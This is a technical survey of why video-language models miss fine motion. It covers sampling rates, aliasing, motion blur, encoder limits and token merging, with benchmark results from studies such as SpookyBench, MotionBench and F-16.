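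To tell the order of two different events, a model needs at least one frame from each. Cao and colleagues tested this by inserting two short action clips, each 1.8 to 4.5 seconds long, into a longer background video and making a second version with the clips swapped. They sampled frames 5 to 11 seconds apart. By shifting the starting point of the sampling, they could make the same number of frames either land in both clips or miss both. When the frames missed, the two versions gave a model identical input, so no model could tell them apart. When a frame landed in each clip, five of the nine open models could identify the order, but the other four still could not.

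### What the camera does not record

Sending every recorded frame to the model would not remove the problem, because the camera also samples the scene. At 30 fps, it can represent repeated movements of up to 15 cycles a second. A three-bladed fan that turns ten times a second moves 30 blades past any point each second, so it appears still in the recording.

For each recorded frame, the sensor also adds up light over a period called the exposure, while the shutter is open. With an exposure of 1/60 second at 30 fps, the shutter is closed half the time, and a 5-millisecond event has about a one in three chance of falling entirely within a closed period. Objects that move while the shutter is open appear blurred. A hand moving at two metres per second covers more than 3 centimetres in one exposure, enough to blur the fingers. Lengthening the exposure reduces the time the shutter is closed, so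 the camera misses fewer events, but it also increases the blur.

Interpolation software, which generates new frames between the recorded ones, cannot remove motion blur or correct a false direction of motion. *Across Scales & Across Dimensions* (Pollak Zuckerman, Naor and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a fan that turns quickly clockwise but appears blurred and turning counter-clockwise in the recording. Interpolation adds more blurry frames, and the fan still turns the wrong way, though more smoothly.

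Blur still preserves a clue to an object's true speed. A fan that really turned slowly counter-clockwise would look sharp, so a smeared fan with the same apparent motion must be moving faster. Pollak Zuckerman and colleagues trained a small network on the video itself to use this clue, and it restored the correct direction of the fan. The network infers the motion from the blur and from similar patterns elsewhere in the video, so it cannot recover an event that happened while the shutter was closed and left no trace in the frames.

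This clue gets weaker when software drops native frames, because a 1 fps sample keeps one short exposure out of 30. Signal engineers normally average neighbouring samples before discarding any, which turns motion too fast for the sampling rate into blur instead of false slow motion. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this remedy doesn't suit vision encoders, which work on separate frames and not on blends of several.

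### Sampling density in long videos

Qu and colleagues define a question's necessary sampling density as the lowest uniform rate that supplies enough information to answer it. The measure is close to minFPS but applies to long recordings. Their benchmark, LSDBench, has 1,304 multiple-choice questions on 400 first-person videos that last 45 minutes on average. Each question concerns a sequence of short actions within a segment of about three minutes, such as the order in which someone packs groceries. The actions last around a second, so the benchmark is informative about rates up to about 1 fps but is of little use for studying events as short as a palm contact.

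Qu and colleagues tested models on the question text alone, on the whole video, and on only the segment that contains the answer.

| Input | Sampled frame rate | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | 30.2 | 29.1 |
| Whole video, 256 frames | 0.1 fps | 50.1 | Not tested |
| Whole video, 768 frames | 0.3 fps | 52.5 | Not tested |
| Whole video, about 2,700 frames | 1 fps | Too long for the model | 56.2 |
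| Segment only, 18 frames | 0.1 fps | 49.6 | Not tested |
| Segment only, 45 frames | 0.25 fps | 53.2 | Not tested |
| Segment only, 180 frames | 1 fps | 56.4 | 64.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL's scores depend mostly on how many frames come from the relevant three-minute segment. When 256 frames are spread across the whole video, about 17 fall within that segment, and the model does as well as it does on 18 frames from the segment alone. The same holds for 768 frames, of which about 51 fall in the segment. The irrelevant frames seem to lower its scores only slightly.

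Gemini 2.0 Flash has a different problem. It received the segment at 1 fps in both tests but scored 8.6 points lower when the other 42 minutes were included. No relevant frame was missing, so the loss must come from difficulty finding or using the right frames among 2,700. Sampling a whole video densely can therefore lower scores, which is one reason developers try to sample densely only where needed.

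LSDBench provides weaker evidence that its questions need a high frame rate. Sampling ten times as many frames from the segment raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by only 6.8 points. By the formula, a one-second action has a 10% chance of appearing in the frames sampled at 0.1 fps, yet at that rate the model still scored almost 20 points above its text-only result. Language models wrote the questions, and nobody measured how densely frames must be sampled to answer each one. Many of the answers can probably be guessed from the setting and a few scattered frames.

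### Clinicians and models on the same frames

Testing people on the same sampled frames as a model can separate the information that sampling removed from the information the model failed to use. In *Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)*, Zhang, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) did this with hospital recordings of seizures. Their dataset has 438 videos of 116 adult patients, labeled for 20 visible signs that neurologists use in diagnosis. Clinicians and models both worked from 2 fps copies of the videos.

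The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported signs that were really there with the share of real signs that were reported. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Clinicians at 2 fps | Best model at 2 fps |
|---|---|---|
| Arm flexion | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Sustained stiffening (tonic) | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Rhythmic jerking (clonic) | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Face twitching | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Eye blinking | 0.52 | 0.43 |
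| Direction of head turning | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Epileptic or non-epileptic seizure | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The clinicians did worst on eye blinking. A blink usually lasts between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, so it has a 20% to 80% chance of appearing at 2 fps, and a run of rapid blinks can look like a few unrelated eye closures. Some of the difficulty doesn't come from sampling, however. When trained annotators and clinicians labelled 75 videos independently, their agreement was 0.64 on rapid blinking and 1 on rhythmic jerking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Zhang and colleagues don't give the clinicians' scores at the native frame rate, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop to 0.52 comes from the missing frames.

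The clinicians scored 0.83 on face twitching, so the 2 fps frames did contain most of the necessary evidence, but the best model scored about half as high. The gap was even larger for the direction of head turning. At 2 fps, any rhythm faster than one jerk a second aliases, yet the clinicians recognised rhythmic jerking well. They only had to say whether it was present, and a wrong apparent speed has little effect on that answer.

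Raising the frame rate helped the models most on the fast signs, where it recovered part of what sampling had lost. At 2, 4 and 10 fps, the scores on rhythmic jerking were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.66, and those on blinking were 0.08, 0.15 and 0.19. Face twitching, for which clinicians had shown that 2 fps was enough, stayed at 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34.

The best system scored higher than the clinicians in diagnosis, 0.96 to 0.91. In this system, a model trained on seizure videos listed the signs, and a conventional classifier used the list to make a diagnosis. The classifier relied most on head turning and stiffening, which are slow enough to be captured at 2 fps. The test set has only 82 videos from 24 patients, so the difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

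### Small shifts in frame timing

An evenly spaced sampler can take its first frame at the very beginning of the video or half a sampling interval later, and developers rarely report which. Zhu and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by giving open models eight frames per video on questions from EgoSchema, MVBench and Video-MME, then shifting all eight by a third of an interval. To control for the order of the answer options, they asked each question under ten orderings and took the most common answer.

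The shift changed the answer to 18.7% of the questions for Qwen3-VL-8B and 20.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Running the same frames again changed only 2.3% and 3.7% of answers. Accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Two existing samplers, one taking the first frame of each interval and the other the middle frame, led to different answers on 23.6% of the questions but scored within a point of each other.

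These benchmarks contain few fast movements, and a person could verify a typical answer at less than 1 fps. But eight frames from a three-minute EgoSchema clip amount to 0.04 fps, which is too sparse even for that check, so some answers probably changed because the shifted frames included or missed something relevant. More frames made the answers steadier. On EgoSchema, 24.0% of answers changed with 4 frames and 12.4% with 32, while on Video-MME the figures were 34.7% and 22.1%.

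A stricter control from Zhu and colleagues suggests that many of the answers were unstable even without a frame shift. They split the ten orderings of the answer options into two groups of five and compared the groups' most common answers. These differed on about 19% of the questions when the frames were identical and on 25% to 28% when the frames were shifted. Shifting the frames therefore added 6 to 9 percentage points to the disagreement caused by option order alone. Averaging a model's answer probabilities over three shifted sets of eight frames made the answers steadier but took three times the computation.

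Part of the sensitivity may come from how models represent time. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, trace it to rotary position embedding, a common method of telling a language model where each token belongs. The method rotates each token's vector by angles that grow with its position, at many different speeds. When the model compares two tokens to decide how much attention one should pay to the other, the result is roughly

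match in content × average of cos(speed × time gap) over all the speeds

An average of cosines goes up and down as the time gap changes, so a frame that shows the key event can land in a dip and get little weight while a less relevant neighbour lands on a peak.

Sun and colleagues smooth these ripples without retraining. The model compares tokens in parallel units called attention heads. Their method shifts the time positions by half a step for half of the heads, so the dips of one group partly cancel the peaks of the other. With the same number of tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 16.0% to 18.3% on hand gestures (20BN-Jester), from 44.9% to 48.2% on general actions (Kinetics-700) and from 71.5% to 73.3% on TempCompass. The gains were largest with sparse frames and disappeared as the frames became dense.

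Sun and colleagues measured accuracy but did not count how many answers changed after a shift, so their results don't establish how much of the instability the ripples cause. The gains are also small compared with the remaining errors, since the model still misidentified more than four out of five gestures with the smoothing.

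## Encoding each frame separately and the loss of small changes

The language model receives only the vision encoder's output vectors, so it cannot detect a movement that doesn't affect them, even if the encoder processed every frame of the original video. Unlike the losses from frame sampling, the encoder's losses follow no simple formula, because what it keeps depends on its training.

### Training on pictures and captions

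*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) describes three stages in training a typical video-language model. Developers first train the vision encoder on images or video alone. They then align it with language, usually using the method behind CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 to match pictures with captions. Finally, they connect the encoder to a language model and train the two together to follow instructions. *Exploring The Visual Feature Space for Multimodal Neural Decoding* (2025) lists CLIP and the similar SigLIP among the encoders that such models use.

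The alignment stage works on large batches of captioned pictures. One network turns each picture into a vector, and another turns each caption into a vector of the same length. For each picture i in a batch of N pairs, CLIP's training raises this score:

exp(s(i,i) ÷ T) ÷ [exp(s(i,1) ÷ T) + … + exp(s(i,N) ÷ T)]

Here s(i,j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and T is a number that sets how much small differences in similarity affect the score. The score is high when a picture's vector resembles its own caption's vector and not any other caption's.

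The caption "a person clapping" fits the frames before and after the thumb moves equally well. Recording the thumb's exact position would raise the score only if captions in the batch mentioned it, which they hardly ever do. The same goes for a head turned by five degrees or a slightly bent wrist.

Exact positions may still survive as a by-product, because the score doesn't penalise an encoder for keeping them. The score is also computed from a single vector for the whole picture, while the language model usually receives the patch vectors, which this training shapes less directly. The training does little to reinforce precise position, but how much of it survives has to be measured.

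### A shift smaller than a token

Once the software has shrunk the clapping clip to 640 by 360, the thumb shifts by only about a fifth of a token's width.

The reasoning that gave the chance of catching a brief event also works for space. If an edge moves sideways by s pixels over a grid of squares c pixels wide, and its starting point is random, then:

chance that the edge enters a new square = the smaller of 1 and s ÷ c

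| Frame size | Thumb's shift | Width of a token's square | Chance of entering a new square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 × 270 (thirty-minute video, Qwen3.7-Plus) | 4.5 pixels | 32 pixels | 14% |
| 640 × 360 | 6 pixels | 28 pixels | 21% |
| 1056 × 576 (ten-second clip, Qwen3.7-Plus) | 9.9 pixels | 32 pixels | 31% |
| 1280 × 720 | 12 pixels | 28 pixels | 43% |

If the thumb's edge moves into a new square, the language model can in principle detect that a different token now contains it. At 640 by 360, the edge stays in the same square about four times out of five, and the movement then appears only as some difference between that square's token vectors before and after the shift.

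The pixels change a good deal. If the thumb is 12 pixels wide in the shrunken frame and runs from top to bottom of the square, a 6-pixel shift alters 336 of the square's 784 pixels. The vectors are also large enough to record the change. The first layer of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder turns a 14-by-14-pixel colour patch from two successive frames, which is 1,176 numbers, into 1,280 numbers. But an encoder trained to recognise things can represent both versions as a thumb against a palm, and then the two frames yield nearly the same tokens.

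Extra frames divide the movement into smaller steps. If the thumb takes 0.2 seconds to shift, then at 30 fps it moves 2 pixels between frames, or 1 pixel after shrinking, which is 1/28 of a token's width. To see the full shift of 6 pixels after shrinking, the model has to compare frames from before and after the whole movement, not neighbouring ones.

No published test seems to move an object by less than a patch and measure how much of the shift an encoder keeps. The nearest evidence comes from *JLD* (2026), which uses the vectors of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, to estimate how different two aligned images look to people. The estimates correlated best with human judgements, at 0.850, when they used vectors from the encoder's first processing block. From the third block onward, the correlation was at most 0.780. The encoder therefore seems to lose some fine visual detail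 in its early blocks, and language models usually receive vectors from an encoder's last blocks. The comparison did not involve displacement, so it is only indirect evidence about the thumb.

### Frames that never meet in the encoder

Even if each frame's tokens kept the thumb's position, no single frame's tokens would record that it moved. An encoder f that processes every frame on its own turns frames x₁ to x_N into the tokens f(x₁), …, f(x_N). *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) points out that playing the video backwards gives the same tokens in reverse order, so no token's content shows the direction of time. The language model can work out the direction only by comparing tokens and using their positions in the sequence.

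*Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) confirms this with synthetic videos in which only a ball's position changes between frames. The position has the same distribution at every time step, so a feature that depends only on the ball's current position cannot, on average, correlate with anything about time. The test found no temporal features in DINOv2, as expected for an encoder that handles single images.

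The language model can still compare the frames later, but only if the differences between them are large enough to show up in the vectors. The tokens from successive frames can contain enough information to tell forward from reversed playback, which researchers have done with a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder.

### Motion that leaves the picture unchanged

The escalator combines both difficulties. Zhang contrasts it with a person walking across a room, whose outline and position change between frames and who hides different parts of the background. An escalator's movement is spread evenly over a repeating pattern. The models also failed on Zhang's test video of two neighbouring escalators running in opposite directions.

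The earlier escalator, which moves 1.25 steps per second, shows why. Its true direction appears only above 2.5 fps, so suppose the model gets 10. If each step is 40 pixels high in the shrunken frame, it moves 5 pixels between frames, less than a fifth of a token's width. It doesn't help much when the edge of a step crosses into the next square, because the following step's edge soon replaces it, whereas a thumb that leaves a square isn't replaced. The direction is preserved only if the vectors record where the edges lie within each square, and training on captions does little to reinforce that kind of detail.

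People can use the handrail sliding past a fixed pillar, or the way all the steps move together. Zhang expects similar failures with baggage carousels, revolving doors, flowing water and drifting crowds, all of which matter to a blind person relying on a spoken description.

Zhang also doubts that denser sampling would solve the problem, because a model trained mainly to recognise things may not get a clear sense of direction from such uniform steps. Zhang did not vary the frame rate, so the examples don't settle this.

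### Shapes hidden in moving noise

A cleaner test uses videos whose content can't be seen in any single frame. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 such videos made of black and white speckles. To hide a word, the software fills the inside of the letters with one random pattern and the outside with another. From frame to frame, the two patterns slide in opposite directions while the shapes of the letters stay still. Each frame looks like noise, but people watching the video group the speckles that move together and see the word, which disappears when the video is paused.

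Of the videos, 210 hide words and 184 hide objects. The other 57 come from real footage, with speckles that move in the areas nearer the camera and stay still elsewhere. Six people watched all the videos and identified 98.9% of the words, 98.2% of the objects and 94.3% of the scenes. Three people also watched 120 of the videos at reduced frame rates.

| Frame rate | Words (%) | Objects (%) | Scenes (%) | Average (%) |
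|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 fps | 10.8 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| 10 fps | 35.8 | 80.0 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| 20 fps | 95.8 | 95.8 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| 30 fps | 95.8 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 95.6 |

People would therefore also fail at the default frame rates of Gemini and Qwen. But Upadhyay and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and three Qwen models at rates from 1 to 30 fps, and all four scored 0% at every rate. All 29 models in the main test, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored 0%. The models had to name the content in their own words, so they were unlikely to guess correctly by chance. The scores were still 0% when GPT-4o regraded the answers and accepted synonyms and partial matches. Qwen models often answered "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained.

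Upadhyay and colleagues then tried to fix the failure by training Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on 100, 400 and 1,100 videos of this kind, with 30 passes through the data each time. Both models still scored 0% on the test videos. Two vision encoders without a language model also failed at the easier task of deciding whether a video contained anything hidden. After training on 1,100 videos, V-JEPA 2, which processes several frames together, was right on 52.8% of its own training videos, and the image encoder DINOv3 on 53.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

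Resizing weakens the results for the encoders. The videos are 960 by 540 pixels and the speckles are 1 to 3 pixels wide, but the encoders received frames of 256 by 256. Shrinking frames that much blends neighbouring speckles into grey and removes much of the pattern whose movement carries the signal. Software that shrinks frames for video-language models would do similar damage. Testing larger speckles would show how much of the failure comes from resizing, but Upadhyay and colleagues used none wider than 3 pixels.

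A further experiment shows that the hidden shapes are easy to compute from the full frames. Upadhyay and colleagues ran a standard program for optical flow, which estimates how far and in what direction each pixel moves between two frames. They drew the boundaries between regions of different motion onto the noisy frames and gave the marked frames to the models. With the motion visible as outlines, accuracy rose from 0% to 51.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 0% to 59.1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o identified 83% of the objects and 56% of the words, but only 3.5% of the scenes, where limbs and other moving parts break the boundaries into fragments.

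### How much artificial videos can show

Reading words in drifting speckles, as SpookyBench requires, has no practical use in itself, and in ordinary footage a moving object nearly always has a visible outline. There are natural counterparts, such as a camouflaged animal that people notice only when it moves, but they are rare. The models had also seen nothing like SpookyBench in training. The training experiments partly address this, but 1,100 videos is very little compared with the data used to train a modern encoder, and a larger set might succeed. SpookyBench is therefore strong evidence that these models could not recover a shape from motion alone, but much weaker evidence about how often they miss a nod or a twitch, where each frame shows a clear face.

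Newer models have done little better on the same kind of task. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 CAPTCHAs made of moving dots. A third hide a four-character string, a third a rotating object, and a third a human action shown as a few moving points. Each is a three-second loop at 30 fps with six possible answers. In one version of the test, models received ten frames per second and only had to answer the question. For comparison, the paper also includes a version of the puzzles without the moving background dots.

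| Model | Moving background (%) | No background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0 | 66.3 |
| Random guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Humans | 99.6 | 100.0 |

Without the background, the shapes of the characters are visible in single frames, and all four models in the table read every string correctly. They still identified only 27% to 33% of the human actions, because a few dots in one frame reveal little about what a person is doing. People watched the full 30 fps, and SpookyBench suggests that sampling at 10 fps makes such displays harder to recognise. That could explain part of the gap between people and models, but it hardly explains scores this close to guessing. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. The models also had no software for analysing the video, whereas a model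 that can write and run code could compute the optical flow itself.

Some programs designed for motion succeed on related displays. *Object Segmentation from Common Fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024), cited by Upadhyay and colleagues, reports that a model of the brain's motion-sensitive cells matched people at separating shapes made of random dots, while 40 neural networks for optical flow failed. *GenMatter* (2026) also estimates the movement of dots first and then groups them into objects.

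Some vision encoders now process several frames together, but few respond much to movement in pure noise. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared how four video encoders responded to noise that stayed the same from frame to frame and noise that changed. Only V-JEPA 2.1 distinguished the two appreciably, by a small margin of 0.014 in cosine similarity (a measure of how alike two vectors are, with a maximum of 1).

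### Camera motion in the encoder's vectors

Encoders also lose motion in material other than artificial noise. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell how a camera moves. It slides or enlarges pictures of still scenes to imitate panning, tilting and zooming. The contents of each scene stay the same, so models can only find the answer from the movement.

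When asked to identify which of six kinds of movement a clip showed, the eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Guessing gives 16.7%, and people scored 98%. Longer clips, frame rates up to 60 fps and zooms of up to 3x made no real difference. Many of the movements were large and lasted for seconds, so neither sparse sampling nor a displacement smaller than a token explains the errors.

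To find out where the information disappears, Sethuraman and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's internal vectors. These probes had to distinguish zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The researchers trained the probes on 1,280 videos and tested them on 320 others.

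| Stage of the model | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Last block of the vision encoder | 39.3 |
| Projector | 37.8 |
| Language model, layer 3 | 36.1 |
| Language model, layer 9 | 37.4 |
| Language model, layer 18 | 32.8 |
| Language model, layer 26 | 34.2 |

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the encoder never represents camera motion in a usable form, so later parts of the model can't recover it. They attribute this to the first layer, which looks at patches of 14 by 14 pixels, while recognising a pan or a zoom requires combining movements from across the whole picture.

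The probe may have missed some information about the movement. On 320 videos, 39.3% is well above chance, so the vectors do contain a trace of it. For the encoder and projector, the probe received the average of all patch vectors in each time step. A pan moves objects to different patches, and averaging discards their positions. A probe that kept the positions might have done better.

Feng, Musunuri and Su (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs*, used such a probe on the same family of encoder. Their probe had four small trainable units that could pick out information from individual patches. They used it to recognise 15 kinds of camera movement in one-second clips of eight frames, testing the first layer and four later blocks of the encoder. The deeper the block, the harder it was to recover the movement. This suggests that the encoder's early layers pick up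 camera motion and later ones lose it, which matches the early loss of visual detail in DINOv2. Feng and colleagues suspect that token compression and a lack of training on motion cause the loss.

### A scene spread over several frames

Sethuraman and colleagues also tested whether models can put together a scene that no single frame shows in full. They replaced every frame of a video with four copies, each showing 24 of 128 narrow vertical strips, about 19% of the picture, on a black background. Successive copies show different strips. People watching the altered video still see the scene, because an image persists briefly in human vision after it disappears.

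The next table gives accuracy on 196 questions about events in the videos. For the middle column, the models could answer that the video did not show enough. For the last column, they had to choose one of the other answers.

| | Complete video (%) | Strips, may decline to answer (%) | Strips, must choose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95 | 92 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 8 | 40 |
| GPT-5-nano | 57 | 19 | 31 |
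| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45 | 6 | 6 |

Much of Gemini's drop in accuracy comes from declining to answer, since it got 40% right when it had to choose. The Qwen models' 6% is hard to interpret. The source questions have five options, so random guessing would give about 20%, and these models must have been giving unusable or consistently wrong answers. They also received only 64 frames, and the copying had quadrupled each video's frame count, so many of the strips were missing from their input. Gemini received 24 fps, so missing frames are a less likely explanation for its errors.

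A second experiment removes most of these doubts. It presented the quarters of a still picture either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in a single image. The questions required information from more than one quarter, such as a word running across the middle. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40% correctly from the sequence and 76% from the single image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4% and 48%, and people scored 84% and 96%. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference must come from how the models handle several frames.

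Sethuraman and colleagues trace this to the design of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder. Its first layer combines each pair of frames using nearly identical filters for both, so the result is close to an average of the two. The later layers use attention, which updates each patch's vector with information from other patches. In most layers, a patch can attend only to a window of 8 by 8 patches in its own pair of frames, while four layers allow attention across a wider area. The measured attention between different pairs of frames was exactly zero in all 32 layers, so the encoder cannot relate something in the first pair to something in the second.

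They tested this consequence with a drawing of points joined by lines, again split over four frames. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reported a line whose two ends lay in the same pair of frames. It never found the line that ran from one pair to the next, even when the line was 10 pixels thick and filled most of a patch's width, so visibility was clearly not the problem.

The encoder's design is probably only part of the explanation. The language model can attend to the tokens of all frames, and Sethuraman and colleagues found that it does. It had the tokens from both ends of the missing line and still failed to connect them. Evidently it has not learned to compare frames reliably. Researchers cannot inspect Gemini or the GPT models in the same way, so it is unknown whether those models' errors on the same tests have the same cause.

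## Merging visual tokens over time

Qwen2.5-VL joins frames in pairs because every extra token takes time and memory to process. According to *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026), 32 frames give Qwen3-VL about 3,000 visual tokens, which account for most of the wait before an answer begins. In *EchoPrune*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed the open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B on 160 frames. It took 4.4 seconds to start answering, including 2.8 seconds in the language model. Live video is harder because the model has to keep earlier tokens in memory. In *From Overhead to Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that after an hour of video, a small Qwen3-VL model needed 57 GiB of memory and 4.4 seconds for each new step.

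Developers shrink the token stream in five main ways, and some systems combine several.

| Method | What happens to the frames |
|---|---|
| Joining in the first layer | One set of filters reads two frames together, and the encoder treats the result as a single picture |
| Averaging | The encoder processes each frame, then software averages the vectors at each position |
| Learned compression | A trained layer turns the vectors of several frames into one set |
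| Dropping | Software removes tokens that resemble those of the previous frame |
| Slow-fast streams | The model gets a few frames in detail and many more coarsely |

### What an average keeps

The spot where the palms meet in the clapping clip can be labeled 1 in frames where they touch and 0 in frames where they are apart.

| What happens | Four frames | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
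| One brief contact | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| Two brief contacts | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| One longer contact | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Touching, then apart | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Apart, then touching | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

The brief contact keeps a quarter of its contrast. In general, an event that fills m of k averaged frames keeps m ÷ k of its contrast. Averaging four frames also halves the random noise, so the contact stands out from the noise half as clearly as it did in its own frame. The last four rows all average 0.5, although they differ in the number or order of contacts.

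Averaging two frames also erases the direction of motion. If an object is in the left square in frame A, written (1, 0), and in the right square in frame B, written (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) whichever frame comes first. Unequal weights would preserve the direction. With 0.7 for the earlier frame and 0.3 for the later one, a movement to the right gives (0.7, 0.3) and a movement to the left gives (0.3, 0.7). Qwen2.5-VL's first layer could weight the frames differently, but its filters for the two frames are nearly identical.

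Merging loses information only within each group. Tokens from successive groups still reach the language model in order, so they can preserve a movement that spans several groups.

Merging frames that are far apart causes a different problem. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* compares a merged pair from a sparsely sampled video to a double exposure on film, because the two frames often show unrelated scenes. In a one-hour video, even 256 evenly spaced frames are 14 seconds apart. Encoding each frame separately raised accuracy on sparsely sampled videos by 2.4 to 3.8 points on three models, but used twice as many tokens.

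### Through-Encoder Fusion

Most merging schemes combine information across frames only during compression. Hong and colleagues, who built MotionBench, call this shallow fusion. They give the example of a runner whose position and posture change from frame to frame. A small merging layer has to match the runner across frames before it can compress the frames sensibly. Through-Encoder Fusion uses the whole encoder to do this matching.

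The method groups k neighbouring frames. In every layer of the encoder, each patch attends to all patches in its group. A learned filter spanning k frames and two by two patches then turns the group into one set of tokens. With frames of 224 by 224 pixels and 14-pixel patches, each frame has 256 patches, so a group of four has 1,024. The language model receives 64 tokens for the whole group instead of 64 per frame. The encoder makes four times as many patch comparisons as it would if it processed each frame separately, and frames in different groups still can't attend to each other.

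Hong and colleagues compared this with four existing designs. They built all of them on the same image model, GLM-4V-9B, and trained each for 10,000 steps on the same data. The table gives each design's accuracy on half of MotionBench with 16 input frames. Without merging, the model scored 50.5%.

| Where the frames meet | 2 into 1 (%) | 4 into 1 (%) | 8 into 1 (%) | 16 into 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
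| Before the encoder, as in Qwen2-VL | 48.2 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 43.5 |
| After it, in a small attention network (QFormer) | 44.2 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 41.2 |
| After it, by averaging (PLLaVA) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 49.3 | 47.3 |
| After it, in a learned layer (Kangaroo) | 49.5 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Throughout the encoder | 50.4 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 49.6 |

Through-Encoder Fusion scored highest at every ratio. Its largest lead over averaging was 2.3 points, when all 16 frames were merged into one. At a ratio of four, the lead was half a point, which is too small to mean much on about 4,000 questions.

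Merging is more useful when it makes room for extra frames. Hong and colleagues also fixed the language model's input at 256 tokens. The model scored 47.6% with four unmerged frames, 49.1% with eight frames merged in pairs, and 51.0% with 16 frames merged in fours. Plain averaging scored 48.5% with eight frames and 50.5% with 16, so most of the gain came from the extra frames and a little more came from the deeper fusion.

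The model that averages all 16 frames into one set of tokens cannot tell a clip from its reverse, yet it scored 47.3%, about the same as the model with four separate frames. Many MotionBench questions evidently don't depend on frame order, so the benchmark may understate how much information averaging destroys.

### F-16 and sixteen frames a second

In *Improving LLM Video Understanding with 16 Frames Per Second*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied learned compression at a much higher frame rate. Their model, F-16, samples video at 16 fps but sends the language model no more tokens per second than a 1 fps model would.

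An image encoder first processes every frame separately. For each patch position, the model then joins the 16 vectors from one second of video end to end and passes them through two trained layers, which output a single vector. Finally, it merges neighbouring positions two by two, keeping the largest value in each dimension (max pooling).

The two layers are 16 times wider than those of the image model that F-16 extends, so their weights need sensible starting values. Li and colleagues copied the image model's weights into each of the 16 slots, which makes the layers start out as a plain average:

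output = (1/16) × the sum of what the image model's layers would output for each frame

Small random weights added between the slots let training move the layers away from the average. The encoder stayed frozen while the new layers and the language model were trained on general video data.

F-16 beat the best earlier models of its size on MotionBench (54.5% against 52.0%) and on TemporalBench, which tests fine differences in time (37.2% against 24.7%). Its TemporalBench score was close to GPT-4o's 38.0%. On long videos, it did slightly worse than a comparable model. F-16 accepts at most 1,760 frames, so in an hour-long video each merged window of 16 frames covers about 33 seconds, and the double-exposure problem returns.

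The more informative comparison is between two versions of F-16, one trained at 1 fps and one at 16 fps. Li and colleagues then trained both further on the same sports clips.

| Task | 1 fps (%) | 16 fps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics, questions about the routine | 48.5 | 64.1 |
| Diving, type of dive | 76.0 | 86.5 |
| Basketball, whether the shot went in (F1) | 87.1 | 92.9 |
| Football, number of passes | 55.4 | 57.7 |

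Both versions use the same number of tokens per second of video, so the gains come from the information that the extra frames add to those tokens. The gains were largest for gymnastics and diving, where questions often depend on rotation, which is hard to judge from one frame per second. Li and colleagues point out that the basketball model could also use clues such as how players behave after the shot. Counting passes barely improved, perhaps partly because compression leaves a single set of tokens to represent everything that happens in a second. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on basketball and football, but they weren't trained on these clips, so that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of frame rate.

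The order of the compression steps mattered too. On Video-MME, the 16 fps model scored 65.0% when it merged neighbouring patches after combining the frames and 60.8% when it merged them before. The 1 fps model scored 62.9% and 62.3% respectively, so the higher frame rate made the model worse when patches were merged first. In one example, max pooling raised the similarity between the vectors of a frame and the fourth frame after it from 0.59 to 0.88, removing much of the difference that the next layers needed.

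Li and colleagues argue that the trained layers do more than average. At 8 fps, cutting the layers to eight slots gave 62.3%, while keeping all 16 and entering each frame twice gave 63.9%. But their formula for the cut-down layers does not rescale the sum, so even a plain average would be half its normal size, which could explain the lower score. The sports results are better evidence, because averaging the frames of a spin gives the same result in either direction.

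### Gated Residual Tokenization and the DIVE test

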